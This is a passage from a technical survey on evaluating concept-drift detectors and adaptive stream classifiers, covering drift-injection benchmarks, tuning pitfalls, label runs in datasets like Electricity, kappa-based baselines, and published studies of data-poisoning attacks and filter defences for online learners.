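One study tested ten drift detectors with nine versions of Sliding Heatmap on 16 streams, always with default settings. ADWIN detected the highest share of drifts, but it, SEED and RDDM were among the detectors most prone to false alarms. DDM and Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, gave few false alarms but were slow. No detector was best on every measure. Changing the classifier can reverse a ranking, so a builder who has already chosen a learner would do better to repeat the comparison with that learner than to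 rely on the Sliding Heatmap ranking.

### Injecting drift into shuffled real data

To get known change points in real data, Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle a data set, pick a random onset between 50% and 80% of the way through, and alter the records from there on. The unaltered records before the onset give the classifier time to learn and leave room to count false alarms. They repeat this 50 times for each combination of data set and drift type, with one drift per run. The classifier keeps training throughout, whatever the detector does, so triggering useful updates can't improve a detector's score.

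The procedure uses four transformations:

- Class prior drift drops records of one randomly chosen class with a fixed probability, which makes that class rarer.
- Label swap drift gives all records of one class the label of another.
- Feature permutation drift rearranges the input columns in a fixed random order.
- Feature filtering drift drops every record in which a randomly chosen feature exceeds its median before the drift.

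In the abrupt version, the change applies to every record after the onset. In the gradual version, the probability of applying it rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 500 to 2,500 records, depending on the data set.

The label swap goes in only one direction, unlike the exchange of two error codes in the running example. One class disappears, so the mix of classes changes along with the meaning of the inputs. In two of the seven data sets there are only two classes, so every record after the change has the same label. A classifier can classify every one of those records correctly by always giving that label, which makes this an unusual test of detection.

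Cerqueira and colleagues count an alarm as correct from the start of the drift until a maximum delay after its end, again 500 to 2,500 records. They report precision (the share of alarms that are correct), recall (the share of drifts detected) and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. They also report the average detection time as a fraction of the maximum delay. This average covers only detected drifts, so they advise reading it together with episode recall, which counts several alarms for one drift as a single detection, whereas plain recall counts each alarm. Precision also counts each alarm. A detector with one correct alarm and ten false ones has a precision of 1/11, but if it raises 89 more alarms inside the window, its precision rises to 90/100.

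### Tuning on all data sets but one

Detectors have settings such as alarm thresholds and window lengths, and developers often tune them on the same stream they use for the test. Cerqueira and colleagues instead set aside one data set, try 30 random configurations on the other six, and test the one with the highest average F1 on the data set they set aside. They repeat this for each of the seven data sets. This prevents tuning to quirks of the test data, but it doesn't test a detector on an unfamiliar kind of drift, because the same four transformations appear in both the tuning and the test data.

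Tuning raised the median F1 of most of the 14 detectors. The exception was SEED, which compares blocks of recent and older errors. STEPD, which tests whether recent accuracy differs from earlier accuracy, owed much of its strong result to tuning. These two were the most consistent overall. The average F1 scores for abrupt drifts show how hard the task was:

| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Label swap |
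|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ABCD, watching errors | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ABCD, watching inputs | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The version of ABCD that monitors inputs found almost every permutation, which is easy to detect when a column of temperatures suddenly contains humidities. It missed the label swaps, which no detector can find without labels. Detectors that monitor errors can miss feature filtering, because it removes some inputs but leaves the right answer for the rest unchanged, so the error rate may hardly change.

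Gradual drifts were harder for most detectors, but RDDM, a variant of DDM, had a recall of at least 99% on them, compared with 11% to 33% on abrupt drifts. Its precision on gradual drifts was only 7% to 8%. A likely explanation is that the detection window is twice as long for gradual drifts, which gives a detector that raises many alarms a better chance of a hit. The window covers the transition as well as the maximum delay, and the two are equally long in every data set.

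If alarms fall at random and every alarm inside the window counts as correct, the expected precision is the window's share of the stream, which for gradual drift averages about 11% over the seven data sets. RDDM's alarms were no more precise than random ones. Even SEED was close to chance on gradual feature filtering (9% precision) and gradual class prior drift (13%), though it did clearly better on label swaps (23%) and permutations (33%).

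Long windows inflate recall too. Random alarms that come once per 1,000 records on average hit a window of 500 records 39% of the time, and one of 2,500 records 92% of the time. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the same effect in a neighbouring field, where widening the scoring zone around an anomaly raises scores by chance. Its remedy comes from the comparison of clusterings. For a score V with maximum $V_{\max}$, the adjusted value is

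$$\frac{V-E[V_{\text{rand}}]}{V_{\max}-E[V_{\text{rand}}]},$$

where $E[V_{\text{rand}}]$ is the expected score of a random detector. A recall of 0.96 in the 2,500-record window then becomes (0.96 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92) = 0.5. For drift alarms, the random detector should raise as many alarms as the real one.

Cerqueira and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Iovine and colleagues, who found that Page–Hinkley had a competitive $M_1$. Cerqueira and colleagues rank it among the worst detectors and conclude that tuning cannot fix its poor performance. The two studies differ in classifier, data, window and settings, so we cannot tell from comparing them which difference is responsible.

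The choice of classifier could well be one reason the scores disagree. Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the label swap with five classifiers on one data set, Electricity, and reported that the detectors ranked in largely the same order, but their figures support a weaker claim. SEED and STEPD scored well with all five classifiers, but Page–Hinkley's F1 was at most 0.06 with four of them and 0.78 with the fifth, a boosting method, where it tied for second place. Electricity is also one of the data sets with only two classes, in which the swap leaves a single label.

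### What does shuffling remove?

If a detector flags an unrecorded change in a real stream, the evaluator will wrongly count the alarm as false. Shuffling the stream before injecting drift prevents this by removing any other drift.

However, shuffling also removes bursts and seasonal patterns. In a real incident log, one failed database may produce 200 similar reports in a row. Shuffling scatters these among thousands of others, which makes the learner's errors nearly independent. A detector designed for independent errors will look more reliable in this test than it would be in use.

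Correlated errors can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose the correlation between the errors on neighbouring records is 0.5 and halves with each further step. The variance of an average over many records is then (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times as large as for independent errors. If the evaluator assumed independence and set the alarm threshold three standard errors above the mean, it is only 1.7 standard errors above it, and the chance of crossing it at a given check rises from about 0.1% to 4%.

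Prati and de Faria tested drift detectors on real data, using thresholds set on shuffled records so that 5% of drift-free runs would produce a false alarm. When they kept the original order within each class and injected no drift, 68% to 99% of runs on the Electricity and Airlines data produced an alarm. Correcting for the dependence between records cut one detector's false-alarm rate on Electricity from 99% to 22–25%, but its chance of detecting an injected change fell from over 90% to below 30%. They attribute the remaining alarms to real drift in the data, which their experiment could not separate from the injected change. Setting thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all injected changes.

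Shuffled tests therefore measure whether a detector can find a known change under favourable conditions, while unshuffled tests show roughly how often it would interrupt its users. As a compromise, shuffling blocks of consecutive records would keep short bursts but break up seasons. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) presents another option, a data generator called CaDrift that can add seasonal patterns and make each record depend on earlier ones. Cerqueira and colleagues list the loss of temporal structure and the assumption that labels arrive immediately among the limitations of their method.

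### Does higher accuracy mean better detection?

When the change points are unknown, developers often judge a detector by the accuracy of a learner that rebuilds its model after each alarm. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) calls this a logical fallacy, because accuracy can improve even when the detector has found no drift. A new model may be more accurate because it was trained on recent data, and *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* shows that a procedure that detects no change, such as a periodic reset, can raise accuracy.

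In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak used a detector that raises alarms at random to measure the relationship between classification accuracy and detection quality. She used eight measures of detection quality. Five were the delay, missed detection rate, time between false alarms, mean time ratio and false-alarm rate. The other three were the average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift (D1), the average distance from each drift to the nearest alarm (D2), and how far the number of alarms departs from the number of drifts (R). A first experiment compared 20,000 pairs of randomly placed drifts and alarms. Correlations between the measures reached only about 0.5, so no single measure can replace the others.

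The main experiment used 500 synthetic streams of 100,000 records, each with between 3 and 25 abrupt drifts. Each of five classifiers learned from the first 200 records and then stayed fixed until a random alarm triggered a rebuild. Accuracy was most strongly related to the missed detection rate, and was higher when the detector missed fewer drifts. But higher accuracy also went with larger values of D1, D2, R and the false-alarm rate, all of which indicate worse detection. The pattern was similar for all five classifiers. A developer who selects for accuracy may therefore choose a detector that raises too many alarms.

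Komorniczak reports positive rank correlations with accuracy for both the false-alarm rate and the mean time between false alarms. This needs checking, because she defines the rate as the inverse of the mean time, so the two correlations should have opposite signs.

In a further experiment with seven generators, the strength of the relationship depended on the generator. It was clearest for Hyperplane, RandomRBF, StreamLearn and OWDSG, in which drifts caused marked drops in accuracy. It was weaker for SEA and almost absent for Sine and AGRAWAL, where accuracy hardly changed at the supposed drifts. Komorniczak created the drifts in Sine and AGRAWAL by restarting the generator with a new seed. In common versions of both generators, the rule that assigns the labels is set separately from the seed. If the restart didn't change that rule, the streams contained no drift, and we can't conclude anything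 about detection from the missing correlation.

Komorniczak also compared abrupt, gradual and incremental drifts on 1,500 StreamLearn streams. For the two slower types, longer detection delays went with higher accuracy more often than for abrupt drift. This makes sense for a learner that rebuilds its model after an alarm, because a rebuild early in the transition trains on a mixture of old and new data that soon becomes outdated. Several alarms during one transition can also help accuracy, although most detection measures penalise them. The relation between accuracy and the missed detection rate was about the same across drift types.

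Random alarms allow a clean experiment because they do not depend on the data, but this also limits how far the correlations apply to real detectors. A detector that watches errors raises alarms when accuracy falls, which could tie accuracy and detection quality more closely together. Komorniczak also increased the alarm probability along with the number of drifts, so any correlation across all the streams partly reflects how often the data changed. An experiment that varied alarm probability and the number of drifts separately would show how much of the effect is due to the alarms.

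## How can a learner score well without adapting?

A learner can have high accuracy over a whole stream without adapting to changes in it. Neighbouring records often have the same label, which makes the next label easy to guess, and builders sometimes choose a learner's settings using the same stream they test it on. Builders who do not know when a real stream changed tend to report accuracy over the whole stream and treat a high figure as a sign of adaptation.

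### Labels that come in runs

A stream has temporal dependence when the label of one record helps to predict the label of the next. The bursts of similar reports in a real incident log are a typical case. A rule that ignores the inputs and repeats the last label then does well. If P(i) is the share of type i, and P(i|i) is the chance that a record of type i is followed by another of the same type, the accuracy of this rule is

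$$p_0=\sum_i P(i)\,P(i\mid i) .$$

If labels are independent, P(i|i) equals P(i), and repeating the previous label is never more accurate than always predicting the most common one. With two classes, repeating the previous label is more accurate than always predicting the most common one when an example of the rarer class is more likely than not to be followed by another of the same class.

The best-known example is Electricity, a data set of 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia. The task is to predict whether the price is up or down relative to its average over the previous 24 hours, and 58% of the labels are "down". Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, calculated that repeating the last label would be right 51% of the time if the labels were independent, but it is right 85% of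 the time. A "down" follows a "down" in 87% of cases and an "up" follows an "up" in 83%, which gives 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83 = 0.85. The definition of the label probably contributes, because a 24-hour average moves slowly and a price above it tends to stay above it for a while.

More than 40 drift experiments had used Electricity by early 2013. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, collected 16 published accuracies for new stream learners and found that only six beat the last-label rule's 85.3%. The highest, 89.6%, came from a test on part of the data, so even that comparison is uncertain. Žliobaitė also ran eleven learners, and two beat the rule. Leveraging Bagging, a group of decision trees that replaces its worst member after a drift alarm, scored 88.6%, and an adaptive option tree scored 86.7%.

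### Correcting the score

Bifet and colleagues propose a statistic that measures accuracy from the level of the last-label rule upwards:

$$\kappa_{\text{last}}=\frac{p-p_0}{1-p_0},$$

where p is the learner's accuracy and $p_0$ is the accuracy of repeating the last label. A perfect learner scores 1, a learner that only matches the rule scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

Suppose the simulator in the running example delivers incidents in bursts, so that 85% of records have the same type as the record before. The bursts need not be long for this, as the average run is 1/0.15, or fewer than seven records. A learner with an accuracy of 0.87 then scores

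$$\frac{0.87-0.85}{1-0.85}=0.13 .$$

The learner avoids only 13% of the errors that the last-label rule makes. If the five types were equally common and arrived independently, $p_0$ would be 0.20 and the same accuracy would score 0.84. On Electricity, Žliobaitė's figure for Leveraging Bagging corresponds to a score of 0.22. A learner that restarts whenever the DDM detector raises an alarm was 82.7% accurate, which corresponds to a score of −0.18.

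The statistic is misleading when one class dominates. In the Ozone data set, which records daily air measurements around Houston, 97% of days are normal and the last-label rule is right 94% of the time. Always answering "normal" therefore scores (0.97 − 0.94)/(1 − 0.94) = 0.5 without learning anything about ozone. To correct for this, Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, add Cohen's kappa, which has the same form but uses a baseline that assigns labels at random in the same proportions as the learner. They count negative values as zero and take the geometric mean of the two statistics. For the bursty incidents, with a chance level of 0.20, this gives √(0.84 × 0.13) ≈ 0.33.

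The names are confusing, so a published score is hard to interpret unless its formula appears next to it. In 2013 "Kappa Plus" meant the corrected statistic, but in the 2014 paper the symbol κ⁺ stands for the combined measure. The stream-learning toolkit MOA offers the last-label rule as a ready-made classifier, and its *temporal dependency in classification* lists the statistic as "Kappa+ or Kappa Temp".

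When $p_0$ is close to 1, small differences in accuracy produce large differences in the score. KDD99, a data set of simulated attacks on a military network, contains such long stretches of one attack that repeating the last label is right 99.9% of the time. A learner with 99.8% accuracy scores −1 and one with 99% scores −9, so error counts are easier to interpret here.

The baseline also depends on how quickly labels arrive. Suppose each record in the bursty stream either repeats the previous type or is a fresh draw from five equally common types. Consecutive records match 85% of the time if the probability of a repeat is 0.8125. If labels arrive ten records late, the latest available label matches the current type with probability 0.8125¹⁰ + (1 − 0.8125¹⁰)/5, so $p_0$ falls from 0.85 to about 0.30. An evaluator should therefore calculate $p_0$ with the label delay that the learner will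 face in use.

A learner can reasonably make use of runs, provided the labels arrive in time. Žliobaitė and colleagues tried two ways of helping learners do so. One adds the previous label to the inputs. The other multiplies the learner's probability for each label by $P(y_t\mid y_{t-1})/P(y_t)$, which raises the probability of labels that often follow the last one. Both greatly improved accuracy on Electricity and on Covertype, the forest data set. But the improved learners' accuracy was close to that of the last-label rule or just above it, so most of the gain was available without learning from the inputs.

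### Why needless resets raise accuracy

A learner that has just restarted has trained on only the last few records. In a stream where labels come in runs, most of these records have the same label as the next one, so discarding older records can help even if nothing has changed. Žliobaitė demonstrated this with a classifier that uses only the labels. It predicts the most common label since its last restart, and it restarts with probability ρ after each record. With ρ = 0, it always predicts "down" on Electricity and is right 58% of the time. With ρ = 1, it becomes the last-label rule and is right 85% of the time. Accuracy rises with ρ between these values. If the labels were independent, going from no restarts to a restart after every record would have lowered accuracy from 58% to 51%.

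The 2014 study repeated the test with Naive Bayes, a classifier that does use the inputs, and with restarts at least 30 records apart. Žliobaitė and colleagues compared random restarts with DDM's alarms on three versions of Electricity and Covertype:

- the original stream
- a stream that keeps the order of the labels but shuffles the records within each class, so that the runs remain and each class looks the same throughout
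- a fully shuffled stream, with neither runs nor drift.

More random restarts raised accuracy on the original data and the within-class shuffle but lowered it on the full shuffle. On data with runs, random restarts clearly outperformed DDM. DDM detected no change on the within-class shuffle of Electricity, but random restarts still helped. That version can still contain some drift because the share of each class can vary over time, but the contrast with the full shuffle suggests that the runs are the main reason restarts helped.

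A learner can also score well by restarting at fixed intervals. In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak reports that Bifet's 2017 paper, *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, found that rebuilding a classifier after a fixed number of records gave higher accuracy than all the detectors Bifet tested. In *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts*, Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues (2020) summarise the same paper more cautiously, as showing that a periodic trigger can beat some leading detectors on the Electricity and Covertype datasets.

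### Simple methods on popular drift data

Almeida and colleagues compared simple methods with drift-aware learners on six real data sets and two artificial ones. Their frozen model is a decision tree trained on the first 10% of the stream. The plain tree keeps learning but never deliberately forgets. The remaining two trees restart from scratch, either at random or when DDM raises an alarm. These are some of the average accuracies, in percent:

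| Data set | Last label | Frozen tree | Plain tree | Random restarts | DDM restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.3 | 43.5 | 79.2 | 83.2 | 85.4 |
| Covertype | 95.1 | 53.9 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| Nebraska weather | 68.0 | 68.5 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Airline delays | 58.1 | 61.7 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| Poker hands | 74.5 | 45.0 | 76.1 | 78.5 | 72.7 |
| STAGGER (artificial) | 62.0 | 46.4 | 86.2 | 94.7 | 99.6 |

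On STAGGER, where the rule changes abruptly every 2,000 records, DDM has a clear lead. Its contribution is hard to see on the real data, where it is level with the last-label rule on Electricity, far behind it on Covertype, and behind the plain tree on poker hands. For the weather and airline data, the best restart probability was zero, so the random-restart column repeats the plain tree's results. Almeida and colleagues criticize the data sets because they cannot show whether a method is adapting or merely restarting often enough. They do not conclude that DDM fails to handle drift.

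The frozen tree does worse on Electricity than always answering "down", so something in that stream must change. But the plain tree makes up most of the loss without discarding anything. Almeida and colleagues take this as a sign of mostly virtual drift. Another explanation is that the plain tree sees more data. The frozen tree learned from about 4,500 records, and the plain tree had learned from ten times as many by the end. A frozen model trained on more records from the same period would help separate the two explanations.

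The same study also replaced Leveraging Bagging's drift detector with random alarms. Accuracy barely changed on Electricity (89.8% with the detector, 90.0% with random alarms) or the weather data (78.1% and 78.5%), and it rose from 63.1% to 64.6% on airline delays. The group of trees explains the accuracy on these three datasets. The detector did matter on Covertype and poker hands, where random alarms lowered accuracy by about four and eight percentage points, respectively. This swap is worth copying because it changes only the timing of the alarms. However, results for the same learner can vary between studies. Žliobaitė and colleagues found in 2014 that Leveraging Bagging did worse than the last-label rule on Electricity.

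Runs of the same label are just as much of a problem with images. PKLot consists of photographs of parking spaces, which the learner classifies as occupied or vacant. If every label arrives before the next picture, the last-label rule is right 99.96% of the time and the tree with DDM 99.87%. Labels would not arrive that quickly in practice, and the data set's original procedure provides only 50 examples of each class from the previous day. With only those labels, the tree with DDM is right 86.7% of the time and the plain tree 86.4%.

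The last-label rule is sometimes a weak baseline. Among the 11 real streams that Gower-Winter and colleagues tested, it was right 84.8% of the time on Electricity, but only 6.7% on a set of keystroke records and 0.0% on Rialto, where neighbouring records almost never share a label. On a stream like Rialto, the corrected statistic equals plain accuracy, even though a learner could exploit the fact that labels rarely repeat. A better baseline predicts the label that has most often followed the most recent one. It needs only a table of label pairs and can predict alternating labels as well as runs.

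Researchers still use the Electricity dataset. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports an error rate on it that settles at around 0.146, without the jumps found in earlier work, and suggests that the model's ability to adapt may be the reason. The last-label rule has an error rate of 0.147, so the model's error rate is not evidence that it is adapting, though it may well be.

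### Tuning on the test stream

Every adaptive learner has settings that control how fast it forgets, such as a window length, a learning rate or the interval between rebuilds. The best values depend on how often the data change. As a simple model, take a learner that trains on the last w records. Having few examples costs it about a/w extra errors per record, and each change costs about bw extra errors while the old records leave the window. Over N records with K changes, the total is

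$$E(w)=\frac{aN}{w}+bKw, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad w^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{aN}{bK}} .$$

When changes are four times as frequent, the best window is half as long. A builder who tries every window length on the whole test stream and keeps the best one has therefore tuned the learner to how often that stream changes, which nobody would know in advance in real use.

Tuning can also fit a learner to the exact time of a change. Suppose the builder of an incident classifier tries several rebuilding intervals on the running example and finds that 4,000 records works best. The learner then restarts at record 4,000, just as the two error codes swap meanings, and seems to react instantly. If the swap came at record 2,500 instead, the same learner would keep its old rules for another 1,500 records and get about 300 more answers wrong, since the swap affects a fifth of the records. Repeating the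 test with new seeds would not reveal the problem, because the swap would still come at record 4,000.

Trying many settings can inflate a score even when the settings are equally good. If a builder tries 100 such settings, and chance moves each accuracy independently by half a percentage point (one standard deviation), the best will score about 1.25 points above their true accuracy. A baseline with a single setting gets no such increase. Tuning can also inflate baseline scores. Almeida and colleagues chose the restart probability that worked best on each data set, so their figures for random restarts are somewhat too high. Their result for poker hands does not depend on this, because the plain tree, which has no restart probability to tune, also beats DDM.

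A simple precaution is to tune on an early part of the stream and score only the rest. *AIBL* (2026), which describes a learner that predicts from stored examples, uses the first 5,000 records of Electricity to set up the learner, the next 5,000 to choose its parameters, and the remaining 35,312 to test it. It gives no recovery times because the data set has no marked change points. Tuning this way works well only if the early part contains some change. In the running example, the first 2,000 records contain none, so K is zero and the formula favours an unlimited window, which is the worst choice for the later records.

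With a simulator, the builder can generate separate tuning streams that vary in the number, timing and size of their changes, then fix every setting before running the test stream. Cerqueira and colleagues follow similar reasoning when they tune drift detectors on all data sets but one. The baselines need the same tuning streams and number of trials as the learner.

### Baselines and what they rule out

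Suppose that the learner under test is right on 80% of the 1,000 records after the swap, with records drawn independently and the five types equally common. The other figures in the table are also illustrative:

| Method | Accuracy, records 4,001 to 5,000 |
|---|---|
| Last label | 0.20 |
| Model frozen at record 4,000 | 0.70 |
| Model rebuilt every 500 records from the latest 500 | 0.78 |
| Learner under test | 0.80 |
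| Same learner, told of the swap at record 4,000 | 0.84 |

The frozen model shows whether the swap required any adaptation. If its accuracy had stayed at 0.88, the swap would have been harmless, and a good score afterwards would be little evidence of adaptation. The frozen model should be a copy of the learner taken just before the swap, so that the two differ only in what they learned afterwards. The last-label rule scores 0.20, so runs of the same label can't explain the result. In the bursty version of the stream, that rule would score 0.85 and beat every other method in the table.

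Scheduled retraining tests whether fresh data alone would have been enough. Here it accounts for eight of the ten points that separate the learner from the frozen model, so the learner's own way of reacting adds only two. The evaluator has to fix the schedule without looking at the change points, and should average over several starting offsets in case one coincides with a change. Gower-Winter and colleagues distinguish two effects of retraining. Moving the end of the training window forward adds new records, and moving its start forward removes old ones, which may still be valid. They therefore retrained one random forest every 50 records on the latest 50, and another equally often on all records so far. Comparing the two shows whether removing old records helps or whether adding new ones is enough. For a learner with a drift detector, random restarts at the same average rate as the detector's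 alarms are a closer comparison than scheduled retraining.

Comparison with the learner that is told of the swap separates the effect of slow detection from that of slow learning. The four points between 0.80 and 0.84 are lost to not knowing when the change came. The remaining distance to 0.88, the level that the learner eventually reaches on the new concept, is lost to relearning. If "told" means a complete restart at an abrupt change, no extra run is necessary, because the expected accuracy curve is the one from the pure stream B in recovery analysis, shifted to start at record 4,000. But a complete restart also discards the four-fifths of the answers that are still correct, so a learner that isn't told and keeps them could do better. A stricter comparison tells the learner which two error codes changed and lets it keep the rest.

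A learner that knows the change points won't necessarily score highest on a stream with runs of the same label. On data like Electricity, a learner that restarts only at true changes could score lower than one that restarts every 30 records, for the reasons Žliobaitė and colleagues found. Giving every method the previous label as an extra input removes much of the advantage of frequent restarts.

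## How is robustness to poisoned data tested when the model keeps updating?

In the running example, the simulator can falsify up to 5% of the labels, or 500 in 10,000 records. Falsifying 500 labels at random barely affects many learners, but an attacker who chooses them well can keep a learner wrong about one error code for most of the stream. A test of robustness to poisoning therefore has to start with a threat model.

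### The parts of a threat model

For a stream, the threat model should cover six points. The last column describes a possible attacker in the running example.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the learner, its defences and the data | The learning method and all past records, but no future ones |
| Budget | How many records the attacker can alter or add, and by how much | 500 records |
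| Timing | When the attacker can act | Records 3,001 to 5,000 |
| Control | Whether the attacker sets labels, inputs or both | Labels only |
| Goal | Which errors the attacker wants, and when | Time-outs filed as storage faults, for as long as possible |
| Feedback | Whether the attacker sees the model respond | Sees each prediction before choosing the next label |

Timing and feedback can matter a great deal in a stream, but they hardly matter for a model that trains once, because the attacker finishes before training starts. The attacker in the table controls 5% of the whole stream but 25% of the labels between records 3,001 and 5,000, so an evaluator should report both shares.

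The score also has to match the goal. Time-outs make up only a tenth of the records, so the error rate on time-outs shows the effect of this attack much more clearly than overall accuracy does.

### Random noise and chosen poison

Suppose chance picks a share ε of the labels and replaces each with one of the other four incident types, all equally likely. A rule with a true error rate of R then disagrees with the delivered labels at a rate of

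$$D=(1-R)\,\varepsilon+R\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)=\varepsilon+\left(1-\frac{5\varepsilon}{4}\right)R .$$

With 5% of labels false, the rate of disagreement with the labels, D, is 0.05 + 0.9375R, where R is the true error rate. The rule with the fewest true errors therefore still has the fewest disagreements, and a learner with enough data will prefer it. Diochnos (2026) explains this result for two classes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* and contrasts it with poisoning, where a fairly modest budget can lead a learner that minimises its training errors to a catastrophically bad rule.

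These results concern learning from one batch of data. A streaming learner with a short memory, such as one that stores only the latest label for each error code, can perform worse under random noise too.

A steadier learner predicts the most common label among the last 20 reports with the same error code. Without the swap and the certificate faults, about 1,000 of the 10,000 reports are time-outs, and all of those are network faults. If 5% of all labels, or 500, are falsified at random, only about one of the 20 labels is false and the majority is almost always right. An attacker can instead use the 500 false labels to mark 11 of every 20 time-outs as storage faults. The learner then gets nearly every time-out wrong for about 900 time-outs. This lowers accuracy over the whole stream by about nine percentage points, while random noise lowers it by almost nothing.

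A benchmark that flips labels at random measures how well a model tolerates careless labelling. Random flips are only one of many ways an attacker could corrupt the same amount of data, so the result is at best a lower limit on the harm an attacker could do.

### What an attacker gains from the order of the records

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, tested whether an attacker benefits from knowing that the data arrive in sequence. Their learner separates two classes by online gradient descent, adjusting its weights slightly after each record to reduce its loss on that record. The attacker knows the entire stream in advance, including its order, and can alter up to K of its T records, as long as the altered records stay within the normal range of inputs.

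They distinguish two goals. Let $f(w_t)$ be the error rate of the model after t records:

$$\text{semi-online: maximise } f(w_T),\qquad \text{fully online: maximise } \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t) .$$

The semi-online goal applies to a model that is deployed after it finishes training on a stream. An adaptive learner keeps training while deployed, so the fully online goal is usually more relevant.

Wang and Chaudhuri compared their attacks, which used the order of the records, with two simpler ones. One generated harmful records without regard to order and put them at random positions. The other flipped labels at the start, at the end or at random positions, and they kept whichever placement worked best. Neither did as much damage as the best order-based attack. The order-based attacks were highly effective on handwritten digits, clothing images and spam, but not on an artificial data set with two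 inputs.

The study was small, with streams of 400 records and results averaged over eight runs. It also let attackers alter a large share of the stream. In Wang and Chaudhuri's analysis of where one attack placed its poisoned records, the limit was 10% to 40%, depending on the data set. The results therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who controls 1%.

The best positions for an attack depended on the learner's step size. With a constant or slowly shrinking step, semi-online attackers did best near the end of the stream, while fully online attackers mostly chose the beginning or spread their changes out. With a rapidly shrinking step, the beginning was best for both kinds of attacker, because later records barely changed the model. Such a learner would look robust in a test that poisons only the last part of the stream, yet Wang and Chaudhuri found it the most vulnerable. An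 evaluator should therefore try several positions and report the worst result.

### Planning ahead without knowing the future

Few real attackers know the whole future stream. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave their attacker only the past records, the current model and the rule by which it updates. They treat the attack as a control problem. The attacker plans a series of altered records, delivers the first, observes the next genuine record and plans again. The plan minimises

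$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[\lambda\,g_{\text{model}}(\theta_t)+g_{\text{change}}(z_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $g_{\text{model}}$ measures how far the model $\theta_t$ is from the one the attacker wants, and $g_{\text{change}}$ measures how much the delivered record $a_t$ differs from the genuine record $z_t$. The weight λ balances the two, and γ, set to 0.99, gives later costs slightly less weight.

In a toy experiment, the learner estimated the centres of two clusters, which were really at −1 and 1, and the attacker tried to move the estimates to −3 and 3. These were the costs over 500 records, where a lower cost is better for the attacker:

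| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy, minimises the cost of the current record only | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 records ahead | 1,265 |
| Follows a policy learned in advance by trial and error | 1,267 |
| Knows the whole future stream | 1,256 |

The planning attacker did almost as well as one that knew the future. The greedy attacker achieved only 11% of the possible reduction, because it never made the large early changes needed to shift the model. The planning attacker made them at once and later needed only small changes to hold the model in place.

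Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns in ten tasks on 300-record streams of real data. In all ten, the greedy attacker did only slightly better than no attack. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker in the seven tasks where it could look 80 records ahead. In several tasks, the planner's total cost was higher than the greedy attacker's after about 50 records and fell below it only later. A test that stops early or uses only a greedy attacker can therefore miss most of the danger.

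These attackers could alter every record, with a penalty for larger alterations, so the experiments do not show what an attacker who plans ahead could do by altering only 5% of the stream. The reported costs combine the shift in the model with the size of the alterations, so they do not measure lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by having to estimate the data distribution. With γ at 0.99, however, that limit is below the highest possible cost only if the estimate's total error is at most about 0.01, so the experiments are better evidence of that loss.

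### When do filters keep the poison out?

A common defence is to filter the records before the learner trains on them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out when four defences can stop an attacker who knows the filter and wants to move a two-class model to a chosen target:

- A norm limit rejects inputs whose overall size is too large. It never stops this attacker. The number of poisoned records needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision that the attacker wants.
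- A labelling oracle lets the attacker submit inputs, but a trusted person or program labels them. It can fail or hold, depending on whether correctly labelled inputs exist that push the model towards the target.
- A centroid filter rejects a record that lies too far from the average of its class. It fails if the threshold is loose enough to admit an input of all zeros, because the attacker can then submit small inputs that point in any direction. A tight threshold can block some targets completely.
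- A slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. It scores a record with input x and label y as $|(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)|$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages, and rejects high scores. It too can block an attack if the threshold is tight.

The experiments covered all of these except the labelling oracle, because there were no suitable labelling functions. In the semi-online tests, the slab filter could block attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the valid records. In the fully online tests, Wang and colleagues poisoned a random 10% of the positions in streams of 400 or 1,000 records and counted errors only on the clean records. The slab filter was the most effective on all four data sets.

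Task difficulty also mattered. Error rates were lowest on breast cancer data with nine inputs and highest on film reviews with 100, where the attacks could cause more errors than there were poisoned records. Two constructed examples, both with a norm limit and one poisoned record for every ten clean ones, suggest why. In the first, the input is a single number, 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. Each clean record contains everything there is to learn, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean records. In the second, each clean record involves only one of 10,000 inputs, but a poisoned record can shift the weights of all 10,000 at once, and the attacker can almost certainly make the learner wrong on at least half of the first million clean records. Robustness measured on an easy data set is therefore a poor guide to robustness on a harder one.

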